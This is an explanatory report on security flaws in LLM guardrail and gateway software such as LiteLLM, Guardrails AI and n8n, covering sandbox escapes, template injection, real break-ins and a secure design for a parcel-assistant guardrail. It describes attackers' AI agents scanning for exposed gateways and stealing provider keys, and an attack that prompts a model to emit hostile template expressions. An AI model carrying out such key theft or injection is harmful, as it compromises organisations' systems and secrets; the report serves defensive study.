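In August, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins it had investigated, one at a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers copied keys from the gateway's process and database, installed mining software and set up a way to keep their access. Microsoft has high confidence that they got in by exploiting the exposed gateway. It considers the evidence consistent with an attack through the same tool-server test endpoint, combined with a flaw in a web library that removed the need to log in.

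That does not quite prove which flaw the attackers used, because code that escaped from a guardrail would also run inside the gateway's process and could look the same in a record of the programs that ran. The tool-server flaw is the more plausible explanation because, combined with the second flaw, it required no key, whereas the guardrail flaws normally required an administrator's key. The Hacker News reports that attackers were exploiting the tool-server flaw by June, and Wiz cites outside researchers who link the ransomware group Qilin to the same pair of flaws.

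Another of Microsoft's cases involved RAGFlow, a tool that lets models answer questions from an organisation's documents. After getting in, the attackers changed the program so that it sent them every provider key anyone entered. Microsoft lists several flaws that could have let them run code, including two template injection flaws, one of them in the component that generates prompts. Microsoft has low confidence about which of these flaws, if any, the attackers used. This is the closest case to a confirmed attack through template injection in a prompt-building tool, but the evidence is weak. The third case, involving the workflow tool Kestra, probably began with a flaw in the login.

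Other incidents did not depend on a flaw in guardrail code either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency in June. KBI Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that the attacker had guessed the machine's remote-access login. Attackers also exploited a LiteLLM database flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure in April, according to The Hacker News. In March, somebody placed malicious code in two LiteLLM releases.

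CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, describes decoys that posed as model providers from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Attackers' AI agents used the decoys as their own model and sent them their working notes. The notes covered hundreds of targets, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). The agents looked for exposed gateways, took the provider keys and tested them. Their methods included using LiteLLM's default master key and one of RAGFlow's template injection flaws, but Digital Matters lists no flaw in guardrail code among them. The notes can be wrong about what the agents achieved, but they do show that the operators wanted keys.

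None of these investigations confirms a break-in through guardrail code. Some may have happened, since victims often don't publish the details of an attack. But it makes sense that they would be rare, because an attacker with a working master key can already use the organisation's models, and there were easier ways to run code on the server, which required no key.

### Which figures others can check

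The companies that produced this evidence all sell security products or services. Zenity uses data from its decoys to write its detection rules, and Wiz's article on its decoys ends with a list of products that would help. The companies' figures may well be right, but they have an interest in making the threat sound urgent, as Zenity's phrase "active exploitation" did.

Zenity Labs' replay is the easiest result to check. Anyone can install an affected version of LiteLLM. X41 D-Sec and STAR Labs had independently escaped from the same sandbox. Zenity also published source addresses for the requests, so operators can search their logs for them.

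Other researchers can repeat the searches for exposed gateways, and Criminal IP publishes the query it used. But they can't observe the servers as they were in February, and trying a key on someone else's server may be illegal, so Wiz's count of 294 is much harder to confirm than its total of 3,074.

The decoy totals depend entirely on each company's own records. Zenity Labs does not state in either of its articles how many decoys were running, so readers can't work out how often a typical gateway would receive such a request. Microsoft published network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can compare with their own systems, but it did not name the victims, and outsiders can't check its view of how the attackers got in.

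## What secure-coding guidance asks of guardrail code

Most of the coding flaws in these guardrails violated rules older than language models. The best-known principles for designing software that protects information date from 1975, and later guidance on parsers, templates and sandboxes mostly applies those principles to particular tools.

### Design principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for software that controls access to information.

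The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse anything not expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a gap in a list of permitted things gets noticed because a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. LiteLLM's home-made sandbox relied on a list of forbidden things. LiteLLM's keyword check also allowed requests by default, because it skipped any request whose label it didn't expect.

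Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. LiteLLM broke this rule when it checked code sent for testing but not code saved as a live guardrail. Mistral Vibe broke it by checking only part of a command. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of programs that save time by reusing earlier decisions. For example, a guardrail that stores its decisions on common messages should discard them whenever its rules change.

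Under least privilege, each program has only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit. A function that looks for Social Security numbers doesn't need the keys to an organisation's model accounts, but in LiteLLM it ran in the same process that held them.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised minimizing the machinery that all users share, because it has to satisfy every one of them. An LLM gateway is shared by design. They also expected users to make fewer mistakes when their mental picture of a mechanism matches how it works. A RAIL file looked like a form but could run code, and Giskard's `chat` method appeared to take a message but took a template.

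Saltzer and Schroeder regarded the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A company can have good reasons to run a shared gateway, but the gateway's design then deserves an especially careful review.

### Reading settings safely

*CWE-95*, in MITRE's list of weaknesses, gives more specific advice on eval injection, the type of code injection found in RAIL files. Its first recommendation is to rewrite the program without eval. In one example, a script adds up a list of numbers that a user types. The safe version splits the text at the commas, converts each piece to a whole number and reports an error if a conversion fails. A validator that needs a minimum and maximum length could read its arguments the same way.

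Many Python programmers replace `eval` with `literal_eval`, which accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. An older edition of Python's *ast — Abstract Syntax Trees* recommended it for text from untrusted sources. MITRE now labels this a "discouraged common practice" because deeply nested input can exhaust the program's memory, and notes that the advice in Python's documentation has also changed. `literal_eval` would still have been much safer for RAIL files, since a hostile file could have crashed the program but not taken it over.

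Python's manual once had no warning about passing users' input to eval. DanielRuf (2024) pointed this out in *New GitHub issue #118633* in May, about two months before HiddenLayer first reported the RAIL flaw to Guardrails AI.

MITRE also advises that programs accept only input that fits a strict specification. Its example is the word "boat", which contains only letters but is still wrong if the input should be a colour. Similarly, a guardrail setting that can be "block" or "log" should reject every other word, including misspellings such as "blokc". By default, Guardrails AI did the opposite and left a field unchecked when it didn't recognise a rule.

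MITRE's *CWE-184* recommends deny-lists only for detecting suspicious activity, because they are likely to miss some variants of disallowed input. Developers often use them as a quick fix instead of removing the cause of a flaw. One of MITRE's examples is a text-generation service whose deny-list omitted a character that Windows uses in file paths, so an attacker could delete files on Windows machines.

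Programs should also convert input to its final form before checking it. If a later step decodes the text again, the next program will read something different from what was checked. Mistral Vibe's flaw was similar, because its check and the Bash shell interpreted the same command differently.

For XML files, MITRE's *CWE-611* recommends turning off external entities, which many parsers allow. Besides exposing private files, external entities can make a server contact machines that the attacker can't reach directly. A project that doesn't need XML can avoid the problem by using JSON, which has no entities.

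### Filling templates safely

The developer should write the template, and all other text should go in as values. The April 2025 version of MITRE's entry on template injection doesn't list this among its fixes. Its two recommendations both limit what the template engine can do, which is useful but works better as a second line of defence.

*Sandbox*, the Jinja manual page on the engine's restricted mode, warns that the sandbox "alone is not a solution for perfect security." Even a small template can produce very large output, so the page recommends limits on processor time and memory. By default, the sandbox lets a template call any function the developer passes to it, unless someone has marked that function unsafe. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of default, and it makes Jinja's advice to pass only relevant data particularly important.

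NVIDIA documents a stricter mode for templates from remote users. This mode first reduces the data to plain values such as text, numbers and lists, so a hostile expression has no complex Python objects to access. NVIDIA's reasons include earlier escapes from Jinja's sandbox, with CVE numbers from 2016 and 2019.

A language model's answer should also be passed to a template as a value, not inserted into the template's source. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe an application that passed a model's reply to Jinja as a template, so an attacker could prompt the model to write a hostile expression that Jinja would evaluate. They argue that the model usually doesn't create such a weakness and only carries the attacker's text to a program that trusts it. Guardrail code could have the same flaw if it prompted a model to explain a verdict and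 pasted the explanation into the template for an error page.

OWASP (2026), which publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first and improper output handling is last. None of the ten headings specifically covers flaws in a guardrail's own code, but OWASP links its risks to MITRE's list, and someone writing a guardrail needs both.

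### Ways to run custom guardrail code

Some organisations need rules that a guardrail's settings can't express, so products let them write code. There are several ways to confine it.

| Method | What it confines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list applied to the source text | Only the wording its author thought of | Blocks some harmless code and needs constant additions |
| RestrictedPython | Language features and, with a suitable policy, the objects that code can reach | Rule authors lose parts of Python, and developers must maintain the policy |
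| Separate process with its own account | Access to the gateway's memory and to files closed to that account | Every message has to travel between processes |
| Container | The files, processes and network connections that code can see | Somebody has to build, configure and update it |
| Limited rule language | Everything the language has no way to express | Some rules are impossible to write |

A deny-list may still catch an administrator's honest mistake, such as pasting in a function that opens a file. Saltzer and Schroeder did not count a feature as protection if it only prevents mistakes, because a determined user can get around it.

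RestrictedPython, the library LiteLLM adopted, is much stronger, but its documentation describes it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". The library replaces Python's compilation step. According to its design notes, this is not enough by itself, because the compiled code can still call every library. The developer also has to supply a reduced set of built-in functions and rules for looking inside objects. Omitting the reduced set would repeat the mistake in LiteLLM's live guardrails. The notes also recommend separate measures to protect the server.

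Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* explains that Plone, a system for managing websites, uses RestrictedPython to limit code typed into its management pages but runs developers' add-ons without those restrictions. This division is sensible, since somebody who can install software on a server can already run code there.

If a function runs in a separate process, the operating system enforces the boundary and can kill the function if it never finishes. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* discusses this kind of isolation and suggests RestrictedPython as an "accessory" for code with a narrowly defined job. The process needs its own account, because under the gateway's account it could probably read the same key files as the gateway. The operator must block its network access separately.

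A container normally shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw can let code escape the container. A container also doesn't protect anything the operator puts inside it from code running there. In LiteLLM's default image, for example, the keys were in the same container as the guardrail code.

A limited rule language might offer only comparisons, pattern matches and the words "and" and "or". It has no command for opening a file, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden commands. The program that interprets the rules can still have bugs. It also needs a time limit, because some patterns take extremely long to match against certain texts.

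Such a language would probably be enough for most organisations. It could express two of LiteLLM's own example rules, which block messages containing Social Security numbers and let only engineers send program code to a model. An organisation that needs more should run its guardrail code in a container without keys or network access, perhaps with RestrictedPython inside as an extra layer.

### A worked design for the parcel assistant

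The shop with the parcel assistant could apply these rules by splitting its system in two. A gateway would hold the provider's key and call the model. A separate guardrail service would receive each message and return a verdict. The guardrail would run under an unprivileged account that can read the guardrail's configuration but can't change its program files.

One entry in the configuration might be:

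`{"check": "max_length", "limit": 2000, "on_fail": "block"}`

The service parses this as JSON and looks up `max_length` in a fixed table of checks. It confirms that the limit is a whole number within a sensible range and that `on_fail` is one of the permitted words. If anything is wrong, the service rejects the new file, raises an alarm and keeps using the old one. The file can't run code, but someone who can edit it can still weaken the rules, so changes need a second person's approval.

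A model-based filter complicates the plan because it has to call a model, and the guardrail has no key. The shop could run a small model on the guardrail's own machine, or the gateway could offer the guardrail a service that only sends prompts to one particular model, with a daily spending limit.

To mask text, the guardrail should return the positions of the characters to hide, and the gateway should replace them with asterisks. If the guardrail returned a rewritten message, an attacker who controlled it could insert instructions, much as Obsidian Security did from a gateway it controlled. An attacker who took over the guardrail could still read messages and approve bad ones, but could not steal the provider's key or write the assistant's replies.

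The gateway should keep a list of every request type it accepts and the checks for each. It should refuse any unlisted type, so that a developer who adds a new type and forgets the checks finds out at once. Tests of a rule should call the same function that applies the rule to live traffic. Every hour, an automated test should send a harmless message containing a banned test word through the whole system, once for each request type, and raise an alarm if the message gets through. This test would have caught LiteLLM's label mismatch within an hour.

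For each decision, the service logs the time, request type, version of the rules, verdict and any error. It leaves out the message text, which may contain personal data. The logs go to another machine, because an attacker who controls the guardrail could alter local ones. The shop can compare the gateway's count of requests with the guardrail's count of verdicts to see how many requests had no verdict.

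The shop should also keep the management pages off public networks. X41 D-Sec gave LiteLLM's users the same advice in a list that Solar Designer (2026) later posted to a security mailing list.

With this design, the shop has to maintain two services, and each message makes an extra trip between them. For a small team using a remote moderation service and no custom code, the risk may be too small to justify the extra work and traffic.

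### Failing open or failing closed

Even a well-designed filter will sometimes be down. Suppose this happens 0.1% of the time and the assistant receives a million requests a day, spread evenly. About 1,000 requests a day then go unchecked if the filter fails open, or unanswered if it fails closed.

If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the unchecked requests will include a harmful one about every ten days. Failing closed blocks that message but also leaves 9,999 harmless ones unanswered. If each of those costs the shop 10 cents in extra phone calls, it pays about $1,000 for each harmful message it stops. That is too much to prevent a rude reply, but worth paying if the message could have triggered a $5,000 refund.

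This calculation assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated. An attacker who can crash the filter can choose when it is down, so the average rate no longer matters.

A daily average can also hide one long outage. 0.1% of a year is nearly nine hours, or 365,000 requests. A shop might reasonably accept a minute without its filter but not a working day, so it could fail open briefly and then fail closed.

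Failing open is defensible when a bad message can do little harm, as in a tool that drafts text for an employee to read. Failing closed is better for an agent that issues refunds or runs commands, and for a filter that masks personal data before it leaves the company, because the company can't undo a disclosure.

One product can fail open for some requests and fail closed for others. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but never lets outsiders in. Similarly, during an outage, the parcel assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours but refuse to issue refunds. OpenAI's library uses "fail-safe" to mean letting every request continue, which is nearly the opposite of the 1975 meaning.

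### What these rules cannot do for a model-based filter

Good code can ensure that every message reaches a model-based filter, but not that the filter's verdict is correct. Customers' messages have no strict format to check against, and a program can't convert them to one standard form first, because a model can respond to the same request in many languages and spellings. Safe templates protect the template engine but not the model, which still receives instructions and data as one text.

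It therefore makes sense to use a model-based filter for detecting suspicious activity, as MITRE advises for deny-lists, and to enforce the important limits in ordinary code. For example, the parcel assistant's database can restrict results to the logged-in customer's orders, whatever query the model sends.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment supports this approach. They built a test application in which the model could make the server send requests to other addresses, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The attacks worked much more easily on some models than on others. A developer who relied on the model's judgement could therefore make the application less safe just by switching models. A server that contacts only a short list of approved addresses would enforce the same limit with all seven.

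## Do safety layers get weaker security review?

Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 why deny-lists fail, but LiteLLM's developers still relied on one to contain other people's Python code. To find out whether developers check safety features less carefully than logins or databases, as this example might suggest, one has to compare guardrail code with the rest of the same software, its core.

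Security review includes a project's own checks before a release, the audits it pays for, and searches for flaws by outside researchers. No project seems to publish how many hours of review each component gets, so the evidence is indirect and consists of flaw counts, repair times, severity scores, and the terms of audits and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

### Three answers

One argument that guardrails get less review is that some of the mistakes were basic. Guardrails AI passed text from a settings file to eval. LiteLLM checked the code that administrators submitted for testing but not the code they put into use, and its banned-keyword filter never examined ordinary chat requests. One test message sent through the whole gateway would have exposed the broken filter. A plausible reason nobody caught these mistakes is that people judge a filter by what it blocks, as Unit 42 did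 when it compared three commercial platforms. A filter can do well on such a test even if its own code lets a stranger take over the server.

The opposing view is that young, fast-growing software has these flaws everywhere. A small team adds features faster than anyone can review them, so the login code is affected as much as the guardrails. LiteLLM has had advisories about both, and either part would seem unusually bad to someone who read only the advisories about it.

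Both arguments rely on known flaws, so a sceptic would reject them. A flaw appears in a database only after someone has looked for it, found it and reported it. A component with ten advisories may be badly written, or it may just have attracted ten good researchers. If it has none, it may be excellent, or researchers may have ignored it.

### What the advisory counts include

The closest thing to a census is a study of 295 advisories by Shifat and colleagues. They searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", then sorted the 133 affected packages by purpose. Of these, 84, including LiteLLM, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, including n8n, were general tools that people often use alongside models, and the other 33 had little to do with language models.

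The advisories cited 99 types of weakness. After code injection, the most common were command injection and the unsafe loading of stored program objects, with 22 cases each. About 65% of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity, and about 80% had a fix when Shifat and colleagues collected their data. These types of flaw also occur in other software, which supports the view that AI projects have ordinary security problems.

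But these figures can't show whether guardrails differ from other code. Shifat and colleagues sorted flaws by package, so a flaw in LiteLLM's keyword filter and one in its login code would fall into the same group. The advisories also run only from January 2025 to January 2026, and all the flaws described above in Guardrails AI, LiteLLM's guardrails and n8n's Guardrails node became public outside that period.

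*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts flaws by the model's role in the attack. The study began with 2,888 recorded flaws in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software. Five researchers read the records and kept 116 for a dataset called LiLCVE. In 41 of these, the attack works only if a language model does something, such as write code that the application then runs. The other 75 are in software that uses models, but the attack doesn't need one.

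Of the 41 flaws that need a model, 21 were rated critical, a much higher share than among ordinary flaws. This is not a finding about guardrails, because an attack through a RAIL file or LiteLLM's sandbox needs no model. Both flaws would belong with the 75, beside faulty file handling and memory exhaustion. LiLCVE also covers only 2023 to 2025, so it contains none of the 2026 flaws. It is unclear why Ma and colleagues discarded 2,772 flaws as unrelated to language models, since all of them were in components from a list of AI software.

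Even a separate count of flaws in guardrail code would have to be weighed against the amount of code and the effort people had spent searching it. Suppose a gateway has 100,000 lines of code, of which 5,000 are guardrails, and researchers have reported 20 flaws, four of them in the guardrails. That is 0.8 flaws per thousand lines in the guardrails and about 0.17 in the rest, so the guardrails look nearly five times worse. Now suppose the researchers spent 100 hours on the guardrails and 100 hours on everything else. The guardrails then got 19 times as much attention per line, and their higher flaw rate would be a result of that extra review.

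At least four outside teams examined LiteLLM's custom-code guardrails in 2026: X41 D-Sec, STAR Labs, Obsidian Security and Wiz. The guardrails' sandbox was at most nine releases old when X41 D-Sec escaped from it on 13 February. By contrast, Alfadel, Costa and Shihab (2023), cited by Shifat and colleagues, found that flaws in Python packages often took more than three years to surface. Any review the sandbox had before its release was inadequate, but outsiders found its flaws quickly.

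### From report to fix

Repair times are more informative about how maintainers treat guardrail flaws once they know about them. The table shows the number of days from the first report to a release with the complete fix. For the sandbox escape, the count starts on the day of discovery because X41 D-Sec's timeline doesn't list the date of its first message.

| Flaw | Part | First report | First repair | Release with full fix | Days |
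|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI: code in RAIL files | Guardrail | 8 July 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 71 |
| LiteLLM: sandbox escape at the test endpoint | Guardrail | 13 February 2026 (discovery) | 15 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 68 |
| LiteLLM: unchecked live guardrails | Guardrail | 19 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 62 |
| LiteLLM: keys that widen a user's permissions | Core | 19 February 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 65 |
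| LiteLLM: users who can make themselves administrators | Core | 19 February 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 62 |

Guardrails AI took ten weeks to fix its flaw, and most of that time passed before anyone started the repair. HiddenLayer contacted several administrators on 8 July, and the company replied on 16 July with an email address for the report. HiddenLayer's timeline then has no entry until 6 September, so it is unclear who was waiting for whom. After HiddenLayer answered the company's questions on 9 September, the fix took eight days.

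Disclosure of the LiteLLM sandbox escape went worse. BerriAI acknowledged X41 D-Sec's report on 18 February and expected a fix by the end of the following week. When X41 D-Sec sent an urgent reminder in late March, its email to the technical contact bounced. It then notified a mailing list that Linux distributors use to prepare for unpublished flaws. The list limits how long a flaw can stay secret, and that limit expired on 8 April, so X41 D-Sec published with no patch available. The stable release with the fix came two weeks later, after somebody had probed Zenity's decoys.

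This isn't unusual. In the 698 Python packages that Alfadel and colleagues examined, more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public.

Obsidian Security reported one guardrail flaw and two core flaws to BerriAI on the same day, which allows a fairer comparison. BerriAI partly repaired the guardrail flaw in five days but took seven weeks to make its first repair to the core flaws. One would expect the opposite if BerriAI cared less about guardrails.

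There are other explanations for the order. The guardrail flaw let an attacker run code on the server, so it was the obvious one to fix first. BerriAI had also acknowledged X41 D-Sec's report about the same feature a day earlier and may already have been working on it. BerriAI may not have read Obsidian Security's email. Obsidian Security opened a public issue on 26 February to ask whether the report had arrived and was still waiting for an answer on 1 April. The malicious releases in March must also have taken up much of the maintainers' time.

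The first repairs to both the guardrail and the key permissions were incomplete. The guardrail patch left the weak deny-list in place, and the permissions flaw needed three separate code changes.

At least one core flaw probably took longer to fix than any of these. *Security Update* (2026), by Dholakia and Jaffer, who run BerriAI, credits a GitHub user with reporting LiteLLM's weak password storage as item 15484 in the project's public tracker. GitHub numbers a project's issues and code changes in a single sequence, and the guardrail patch of 24 February was item 22095. The project added about 76 items a day over the next six weeks. At that pace, the password report came roughly three months before the guardrail patch. The password fix came after that patch, in version 1.83.0.

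These timelines give little evidence that maintainers neglect guardrail flaws in particular. BerriAI was slow with reports of all kinds, but it is only one company. Guardrails AI has no published timeline for a flaw outside its guardrail functions, because its whole product is a guardrail.

Repair times will be harder to compare in future. In October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that delivers fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. It says it is doing this because AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. For these flaws, the date of the public fix will no longer show when the maintainers made the repair.

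### Why the severity scores disagree

The maintainers' advisory gives CVE-2026-59821, the flaw involving unchecked live guardrails, a score of 2.1, while Red Hat and the NVD both give it 7.2. An organisation that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first would leave this one until last if it used the maintainers' score.

The maintainers used CVSS 4.0 and Red Hat used 3.1, but the version isn't the main reason for the gap. X41 D-Sec also used 4.0 for the sandbox escape, which has much the same effect, and scored it 8.7. X41 D-Sec assumed that the attacker needs only low privileges. That is doubtful, because the endpoint normally requires an administrator's key, but correcting the assumption lowers the score only to 8.6.

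The scorer's estimate of the harm matters more. The maintainers rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while Red Hat rated all three as high. If Red Hat had rated all three as low and changed nothing else, its score would have dropped from 7.2 to 4.7.

Red Hat's score seems more accurate than the maintainers' low ratings, since the maintainers' own advisory warned that the flaw could expose secrets. The maintainers could argue that CVSS is meant to count only what the attacker gains, and a LiteLLM administrator can already run commands by registering a tool server, so escaping from a guardrail adds little. But that argument implies that the sandbox had little purpose.

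Scorers disagree about the sandbox escape too. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050723* (2026) rates it low, while X41 D-Sec rates it high.

| Flaw | Consequence | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: unchecked live guardrails | An administrator can run any code | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| LiteLLM: keyword filter, CVE-2026-12797 | The filter never runs | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| n8n: Guardrails node | A crafted message gets past the filter | 3.7 | 6.3 |

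The 4.3 for the keyword filter comes from Red Hat, and the 2.1 appears in the Nixpkgs security tracker, which tracks flaws in a large open-source package collection. Both n8n scores come from the same advisory, which OSV reproduces. Version 4.0 gives the n8n flaw the higher score, so no simple correction converts scores between versions. LiteLLM's two flaws have the same version 4.0 score, although one can give an attacker control of the server and the other leaves a word list unread.

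CVSS gives broken filters low scores because it measures harm to availability, confidentiality and integrity. When LiteLLM's keyword filter silently failed to run, the gateway stayed up and nobody could read data they shouldn't have seen. That left only harm to integrity, which Red Hat rated as low. The real damage depends on what the filter was protecting, which the scorer can't know. The score of 4.3 may even be too high for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

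An operator knows what the filter protects in their own installation, and CVSS has optional metrics for adjusting the score to reflect that. If the filter were the only thing that stopped an agent from making fraudulent refunds, the operator could reasonably rate the harm to integrity as high, which would raise the score to 6.5. Anyone who sorts flaws by their published scores leaves out this adjustment.

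A guardrail can therefore fail completely at its only job and still rank near the bottom of a list of urgent repairs, but this doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the filter carelessly.

### The same mistakes in the core

If guardrails got unusually weak review, their flaws would probably be of kinds that reviewers had caught in the core code. But in LiteLLM and n8n, the core code had close equivalents of most of the guardrail flaws.

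| Mistake | In LiteLLM's guardrails | In the core of LiteLLM or n8n |
|---|---|---|
| No check of the caller's role | Saving a live guardrail | LiteLLM: changing the gateway's settings |
| Weak or missing sandbox | Custom guardrail code | LiteLLM: testing prompt templates. n8n: expressions and Python steps |
| A failed check lets the request through | Keyword filter | LiteLLM: tool-server logins, and logins during a database outage |
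| Secrets shown to the wrong people | Request headers in guardrail logs | LiteLLM: password hashes sent to ordinary users |

The settings flaw, CVE-2026-35029, may have been worse than the one in live guardrails. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, any logged-in user could change the running gateway's configuration, which could lead to code execution. The security company Lakera reported the flaw.

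LiteLLM's password code probably didn't get careful review. A server normally stores a hash, which is a scrambled form of a password, so that a thief can't read the original. LiteLLM used a weak hashing method and stored some passwords as plain text. Several endpoints sent the hash to any logged-in user, and one login page accepted the hash in place of the password, so anyone who had the hash could log in without unscrambling it.

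The equivalent flaw in the guardrails was milder. According to LiteLLM's incident report of 18 March 2026, if a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a verdict, the gateway could copy the request's headers, including users' keys, into its logs. Administrators with access to the spending logs could read the keys, and so could anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring system. LiteLLM rated the severity as high. Oddly, its advisory for the flaw in the live guardrails, which could expose every secret in the gateway, has a score of only 2.1.

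Core code also failed open. STAR Labs found that if the database was down and the operator had turned on a setting to keep serving requests, the gateway treated a caller without a valid key as an administrator. An attacker who could crash the database could use this to take over the gateway. LiteLLM's keyword filter, by comparison, only let through messages that the model might have refused anyway.

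n8n makes an even closer comparison for the sandbox. It lets users write Python steps in a workflow and runs them in a sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes an escape from that sandbox to insufficient restrictions on built-in Python objects, which is nearly the mistake that LiteLLM's developers made. Eilon Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, describes two more flaws in n8n's core, which took two patches to fix and could expose every credential on the server. One of them scored 10.0, the maximum, according to Underhill (2026), in *n8n Flaw Puts Hundreds of Thousands of Enterprise AI Systems at Risk*.

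Another escape followed in July, this time through the short expressions that users write to pass data between steps. GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) rates its severity 8.8. In mid-August, more than three weeks after publication, GitLab's page for it still had no CVE number. The bypass of n8n's Guardrails node also had to wait for a CVE number, but because this escape did too, the Guardrails delay is poor evidence that n8n takes guardrail flaws less seriously.

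Some failures originated outside both parts of the program. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, despite the changes BerriAI had made after a similar incident in March.

The second answer, that guardrails resemble the rest of a project's code, therefore fits these two projects best. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, who holds a similar view of LiteLLM. He calls two of its core flaws "familiar application security failures" and part of a trend in which AI projects treat basic security as secondary. The article also reports advice from the security company Check Point to include LLM gateways in security tests of web applications and cloud systems, which suggests that companies don't already do so.

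Because the table pairs flaws by similarity, it shows that the core had the same kinds of mistake as the safety layers, but not that it had them at the same rate. Even equal review may not be enough for safety layers, because they handle hostile text, often alongside valuable keys.

### Antivirus software had the same problem

Guardrail code is new, but that can't be the whole explanation, because much older security products, such as antivirus programs, have had similar flaws. Like a guardrail, an antivirus program has to examine hostile input before anything else touches it, and it usually has extensive access to the machine.

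Tavis Ormandy, then a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found serious flaws in several antivirus products in the 2010s. His *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (2016) describes how an email could trigger a flaw in Symantec's products even if the recipient never opened it, because the scanner did. On Windows, some of the vulnerable code ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Symantec's scanner also used open-source code that the company had not updated for at least seven years.

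A scanner has to parse many complicated file formats, and each one gives an attacker another way in. That explains Symantec's flaws better than inexperience or lack of money, because the company was large and long established. Symantec also ran the scanning code with the highest privileges, which made every mistake worse. LiteLLM similarly ran custom guardrails as root alongside the providers' keys.

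Antivirus makers have had decades to learn from such findings. In 2017, Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich reported a flaw in Microsoft's malware scanner, and Microsoft released a fix within days. The next year, Microsoft made it possible to run its Defender antivirus in a sandbox. Guardrail developers could sandbox their own code without waiting for similar reports about it.

Ormandy's work is strong evidence that a security product can be badly insecure, but weaker evidence that security products are less secure than other software, because Ormandy chose the targets and did not search an equal amount of ordinary code. There appear to be no published flaw rates measured the same way for guardrails, antivirus programs and other software.

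### What auditors and bug hunters are paid to examine

Audits and bounties are more direct evidence about review, because they show what a company will pay outsiders to look for. After the malicious releases in March 2026, BerriAI hired the security company Veria Labs to audit the gateway. In April, Dholakia and Jaffer published the first results, which list a critical login flaw that Veria Labs found and the settings and password flaws that others had reported, but no guardrail flaw. They recommended version 1.83.0, which still had the weak guardrail sandbox.

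Without the audit report, there is no way to tell whether the auditors skipped the guardrails. Custom guardrails run inside the gateway, so an audit of the gateway should have included them. If the auditors did find a flaw there, the company had good reason not to publicize it before fixing it.

BerriAI started a bug bounty programme at the same time. It pays $1,500 to $3,000 for finding a way to tamper with LiteLLM's releases and $500 to $1,500 for finding a way to reach protected data without logging in. Both code-execution flaws in the guardrails normally require an administrator's key, so neither would have earned a bounty. The two core flaws that Obsidian Security reported require an ordinary user's key and wouldn't have earned one either, so the rules don't single out guardrails.

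LiteLLM's bounty rules may still discourage researchers from examining its guardrail code. The most dangerous guardrail features are for administrators, so a researcher who wants to be paid will look elsewhere. Even an attack that needed no login would earn nothing if it worked only on a gateway without a master key, because the policy excludes such setups.

The programme has worked for at least one core flaw. In a later update, Dholakia and Jaffer describe CVE-2026-42208, which could let a stranger send commands to the gateway's database. A researcher reported it through the programme, and BerriAI released the fix before publishing the advisory. The guardrail flaw that X41 D-Sec reported was made public before a fix was released. This is the best example of a core flaw getting better treatment than a guardrail flaw, but the guardrail report predates the bounty programme, so BerriAI may have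 improved its process in between.

Automated scans provide limited evidence of security. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* states that a scanner called grype checks all LiteLLM Docker images and finds no serious flaws. Grype compares the packages inside an image with lists of known flaws, so it wouldn't detect a check that LiteLLM's own developers had forgotten, whether in a guardrail or a login page.

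n8n's disclosure programme doesn't single out guardrails either. n8n lists the systems that researchers may test and treats everything else as out of scope. A user on n8n's forum, amadhan882, in *Where to report GitHub Actions workflow security findings?*, quotes the list as n8n's cloud domains and asks whether it also covers the scripts that build the software. The programme has instructions for testing self-hosted copies as well, so the Guardrails node is presumably covered as part of the product. The uncertainty in the forum post concerns n8n's build process, not its safety features.

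### Cheaper review with AI tools

Cohen and Shriki found the unchecked live guardrails by using Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for features that pass user input to something that executes it. The search covered guardrails, model settings, tool-server support and several other parts of the gateway. They also found a core flaw, the broken login check for tool servers (CVE-2026-59822).

In this rare case, the same people searched guardrail and core code with the same tool, and they found a serious flaw in each. The method favoured one side, because a feature built to run Python code is an obvious place to look for code execution. Even so, attackers exploited the core flaw more, and CISA has added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws.

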